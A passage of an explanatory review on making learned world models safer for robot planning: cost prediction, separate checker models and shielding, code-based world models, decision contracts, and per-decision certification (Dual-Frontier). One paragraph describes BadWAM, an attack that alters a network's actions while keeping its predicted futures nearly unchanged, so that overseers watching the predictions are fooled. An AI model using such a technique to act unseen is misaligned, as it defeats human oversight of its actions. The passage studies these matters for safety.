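Wang and colleagues point out that a planner with constraints can't protect against a hazard "omitted from its cost", and that a cost for collisions alone may leave out spills, dropped objects or excessive force. Safety-Gymnasium, the set of simulated tasks used in both papers, includes vases in some tasks and adds a cost when the agent touches or moves them. An agent trained without that cost would have no reason to avoid them. SafeDreamer's image loss may still keep the vase in the latent state. If so, engineers could add a vase cost later and train a new predictor on old recordings. This wouldn't work with a model whose latent state was the same with or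 without the vase.

### Separate models for planning and checking

Another option, which guaranteed-safe AI permits, is to leave the planning model as it is and check its actions with a second model. The hospital robot could plan with MuZero while a model that people can read checks each action. The robot then loses reward only when the checker blocks an action that would have been safe. In the maze experiment, a filter with its own safety encoder let the ball reach as many goals as it did with no filter.

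The checking model can cover much less than the planning model. In *model predictive shielding*, the checker simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback, such as braking, and allows the action only if the whole sequence is safe. If the robot moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², it needs half a metre to stop. A check that takes 0.3 seconds adds another 0.3 metres, so the checker has to predict only what will be within 0.8 metres, not the rest of the delivery. Kim and colleagues describe a version that runs this check inside a latent world model.

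A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose 1% of drip stands have a design that appears nowhere in the training data, and both models miss all of these. Each model also misses 4% of the other stands, independently. Each model then misses about 5% overall. If all the errors were independent, both models would miss the same stand about 0.25% of the time. In fact, both miss it in

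$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.04^2 \approx 1.2\%$$

of cases, nearly five times as often, and the unfamiliar stands account for most of these double failures. Testing each model alone would not reveal the problem, because each would score about 95%.

Wang and colleagues recommend that safety layers use "partially independent observations, models, and authority". If the checker and the model it checks use the same camera, a smear on the lens can affect both. If they share a latent state, the checker can't recover information the encoder dropped. The checker also needs the authority to stop the robot, and must do so in time.

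Shared training data can make both models fail even if everything else is separate. Two networks with different designs could both wrongly predict that a robot can turn cleanly at full speed on a wet floor if they learned from logs in which the robot always slowed down there. An overseer might take their agreement as confirmation, when it only reflects the same gap in the data. To avoid this, engineers would have to gather separate data for the checker, including trials of actions that the planner seldom takes.

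Some recent systems instead use one network both to predict the future and to choose the action. Wang and colleagues describe BadWAM, an attack on such networks that changes their actions while leaving their predicted futures almost the same. Anyone who approved actions by watching the predictions would notice nothing wrong. A separate checker could catch the change if it simulated the command actually sent to the wheels.

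Separating the checker from the planner doesn't by itself cover unlisted hazards, because the checker still needs a definition of harm. But it makes the list of hazards easier to extend, since engineers can change the checker without retraining the planner.

### Writing the world model as a program

If people can write down the rules of an environment, a language model can turn them into a world model made of ordinary code. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, test a system called OpenWorld, developed at the company Quome. It works in four steps:

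1. A person lists the variables, the possible actions and the rules in plain language. The person also states invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as that a queue never contains fewer than zero patients.
2. A language model writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Software runs the function on test states and rejects it if it fails or breaks an invariant. A second language model can also compare the code with the rules.
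4. The agent plans by running the accepted program, with no further predictions from the language model.

Schwoebel and colleagues tried this on three small worlds: a software team's backlog, an orchard shared by several agents, and a hospital triage queue. The programs predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each step directly got none right. Small errors in direct prediction add up over a long sequence, which doesn't happen with a correct program.

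The programs also correctly answered every question about states ten times outside the usual range, while a small neural network trained on 10,000 recorded steps got none right. The comparison favours the programs, because a person supplied the rules and the network had to infer them from data.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that a program is right. Each check raised accuracy on a set of test cases by 24 percentage points compared with accepting programs without checking them. But when a weak language model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, even though no program handled all the cases correctly. For example, an invariant can rule out a negative queue length without showing that patients deteriorate at the right rate.

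Other systems learn the rules from experience. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WorldCoder, in which a language model writes functions for transitions and rewards and repairs them until their output is correct. How good these functions are again depends on what the data contain. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies programs for board games and finds that accuracy on random play doesn't show that a program is good enough to use in play. A rule that applies once in 10,000 moves has a 90% chance of never coming up in a random test of 1,000 moves, but a planner that searches for unusual advantages may find it quickly.

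Physical movement is harder to describe in code than the rules of a game. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested earlier program-writing methods on a simulated two-joint arm, using three language models. Every program moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, instead of calculating its position from the joints. This error is serious, but anyone who knows how an arm works could find it by reading the code, whereas finding it in a neural network would take experiments.

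The approach therefore suits inventories, schedules, queues and games, whose states are already lists of named variables. Schwoebel and colleagues leave environments observed through camera images to learned models. For the hospital robot, a program could describe lifts, battery charge and which corridors connect, but a neural network would still have to find the drip stand in the image. If the network missed the stand, the program would predict the wrong future even if its rules were correct.

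A program also cannot predict anything about a variable that nobody included. But, as with the missing oxygen tubes, an inspector can notice the omission by reading the list of variables.

### Declaring what a model is for

People can also keep an imperfect model and use it only for questions it has passed tests on. Yu and colleagues propose that developers publish a *decision contract* for each world model. Because a model can be faithful only about stated questions, the contract states them. For the hospital robot, it might read:

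- Tasks: parcel deliveries on the ground floor.
- Policies: any route the planner produces, at up to 1 m/s.
- Actions: commands sent directly to the wheels.
- Outcomes: the robot's position, deliveries, and collisions with people or walls.
- Time covered: ten seconds ahead.
- Use: comparing routes.

This contract doesn't cover the model's prediction for a wet corner at full speed, because that speed is outside the stated limit. It also doesn't support citing the model as evidence that the robot avoids drip stands, because they aren't among the outcomes. It excludes using the model to approve actions as safe, because that would need stronger evidence than comparing routes does.

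Yu and colleagues suggest testing the contract with the policies that produced the training data, fixed policies of varying quality, policies that lead to unfamiliar situations, and policies optimised inside the model. For a robot arm working at a table, their example thresholds require the model to rank the effects of different actions correctly at least 70% of the time and pairs of policies at least 75% of the time. Realistic video can't make up for failing these tests.

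The full set of tests is practical mainly in simulation. For real robots, Yu and colleagues propose a smaller version, which they acknowledge is much weaker. It uses a few repeated starting positions and three to five policies, and checks whether the plans the model rates highest succeed. The contract is a reporting standard. It lets an overseer see which questions nobody has tested, but it doesn't make a model more accurate.

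### Certifying one decision at a time

A contract covers a whole class of uses, and a model can be reliable for some decisions within that class and not for others. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, therefore test each proposed decision separately. The agent has a reference behaviour, such as the robot's usual route, and the world model suggests an alternative. The agent switches only if

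$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the estimated advantage of the alternative in the model, $B$ is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and $\xi$ allows for error in estimating $S$. Suppose the model predicts that a new route is better by 0.08, with $B = 0.05$ and $\xi = 0.01$. The remaining margin is 0.02, so the robot switches. If $B$ were 0.10, the robot would keep its usual route and engineers would collect more evidence about the new one. The certificate for pushing a block that Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues tested works in a similar way.

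Gathering evidence deliberately matters because ordinary logs can't always show what went wrong. If the robot arrives late, its planner may have failed to use a correct prediction, or the model may have wrongly predicted that a faster corridor was blocked. If the robot never tries that corridor, both explanations can fit the logs equally well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no analysis of such logs can reliably tell them apart. In 400 pairs of test worlds that differed only in an untried action, methods using the logs were right 50.25% of the time, and trying the action raised this to 100%.

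The evidence needed grows as one over the squared margin between the options. The reason is the same as for a biased coin. After $n$ tosses, the typical error in the share of heads shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To tell which way the coin is biased, that error has to be smaller than the bias $\gamma$, so $n$ must be at least proportional to $1/\gamma^2$. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower limit of this form, which for an error rate of 5% comes to

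$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2.65}{16\,\gamma^{2}}$$

A margin $\gamma$ of 0.1 needs at least 17 real trials, and a margin of 0.01 needs at least 1,656. A number of trials proportional to $1/\gamma^2$ is provably sufficient, and in the paper's experiments the number grew as $1/\gamma^{2.014}$. Close decisions therefore take many trials to certify, though a mistake about one also loses little reward.

Engineers can use far fewer queries by checking many requests against the same evidence. They sample every action in every state and calculate a range of possible environments that contains the real one with, say, 95% probability. They can then test any later request against that range by calculation alone. The result stays valid even if the agent chooses each request after seeing earlier results, because the range doesn't depend on the requests. In one test, Zhu and colleagues certified 200 requests with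 a single set of 664 real queries, while keeping the chance of any false acceptance below 5%. Separate certificates would have taken 350,400 queries, or 1,752 per request. Each separate certificate probably needs more than 664 because the 200 tests must share the 5% allowance for error.

These savings come from very simple environments. In the general version of the method, the number of samples needed for each pair of a state and an action is

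$$n \;>\; \frac{2}{s^{2}}\left[D\ln 2 + \ln\frac{4m}{\alpha}\right]$$

where $D$ is the number of states, $m$ the number of state-action pairs, $\alpha$ the allowed error, and $s$ the margin on a scale that depends on the length of the task. For 16 states, 4 actions and a task of four steps, even the largest possible margin needs over 22,000 queries in total. The test with 664 must have used a simpler setting or a tighter bound. For a building with 10 rooms, 10 doors and 4 actions, the formula gives about 5 billion.

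Zhu and colleagues also describe a version that needs fewer resources and sets $B$ from the model's errors on past requests. It assumes new requests resemble the old ones, and it limits harmful acceptances as a share of all requests, not of accepted ones. A rule that accepted only 4% of requests could therefore meet a 5% limit even if every acceptance were harmful.

In practice the results were much better than that. In 240 new test worlds with 16 states each, the method reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. In a further experiment, a language model had to call software tools, and a second language model acted as the world model and proposed changes to its calls. These are the average success rates on three benchmarks:

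| Language model | Alone | Always accepting the world model's proposal | With Dual-Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 50.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 50.7% | 92.0% |

Accepting every proposal made both systems worse, while accepting only well-supported ones made them much better, so checking a model's advice can improve performance as well as safety. But the certificate, like the one for pushing a block, covers only the stated measure of success. Engineers could subtract a penalty for fallen drip stands from that measure before certifying, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

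### How the four approaches compare

One system can combine these approaches. The hospital robot could plan with a task-trained model, check its routes with a program, and switch from its usual route only when a certificate supported the change.

| Approach | Task performance | Readability | Cover for hazards nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting costs alongside reward | Lost 2% to 70% of reward on the simulated tasks above | People can read the predicted costs, but not the latent state | None, though an image loss may preserve information for adding a cost later |
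| Separate planning and checking models | The planner is unchanged and loses reward only when the checker blocks safe actions | Depends on the checking model, which can be one that people can read | None by default, but engineers can extend the checker without retraining the planner |
| World model written as a program | Exact in three small worlds with written rules; unsuited to raw camera images | High, because people can read and correct each rule | None by default, but readers can see which variables are missing |
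| Decision contract and Dual-Frontier | No measurements for the contract; Dual-Frontier raised success with software tools from 63–74% to about 92% | The model stays as opaque as before, but people can see what it has been tested for | None, because both cover only the stated outcomes |
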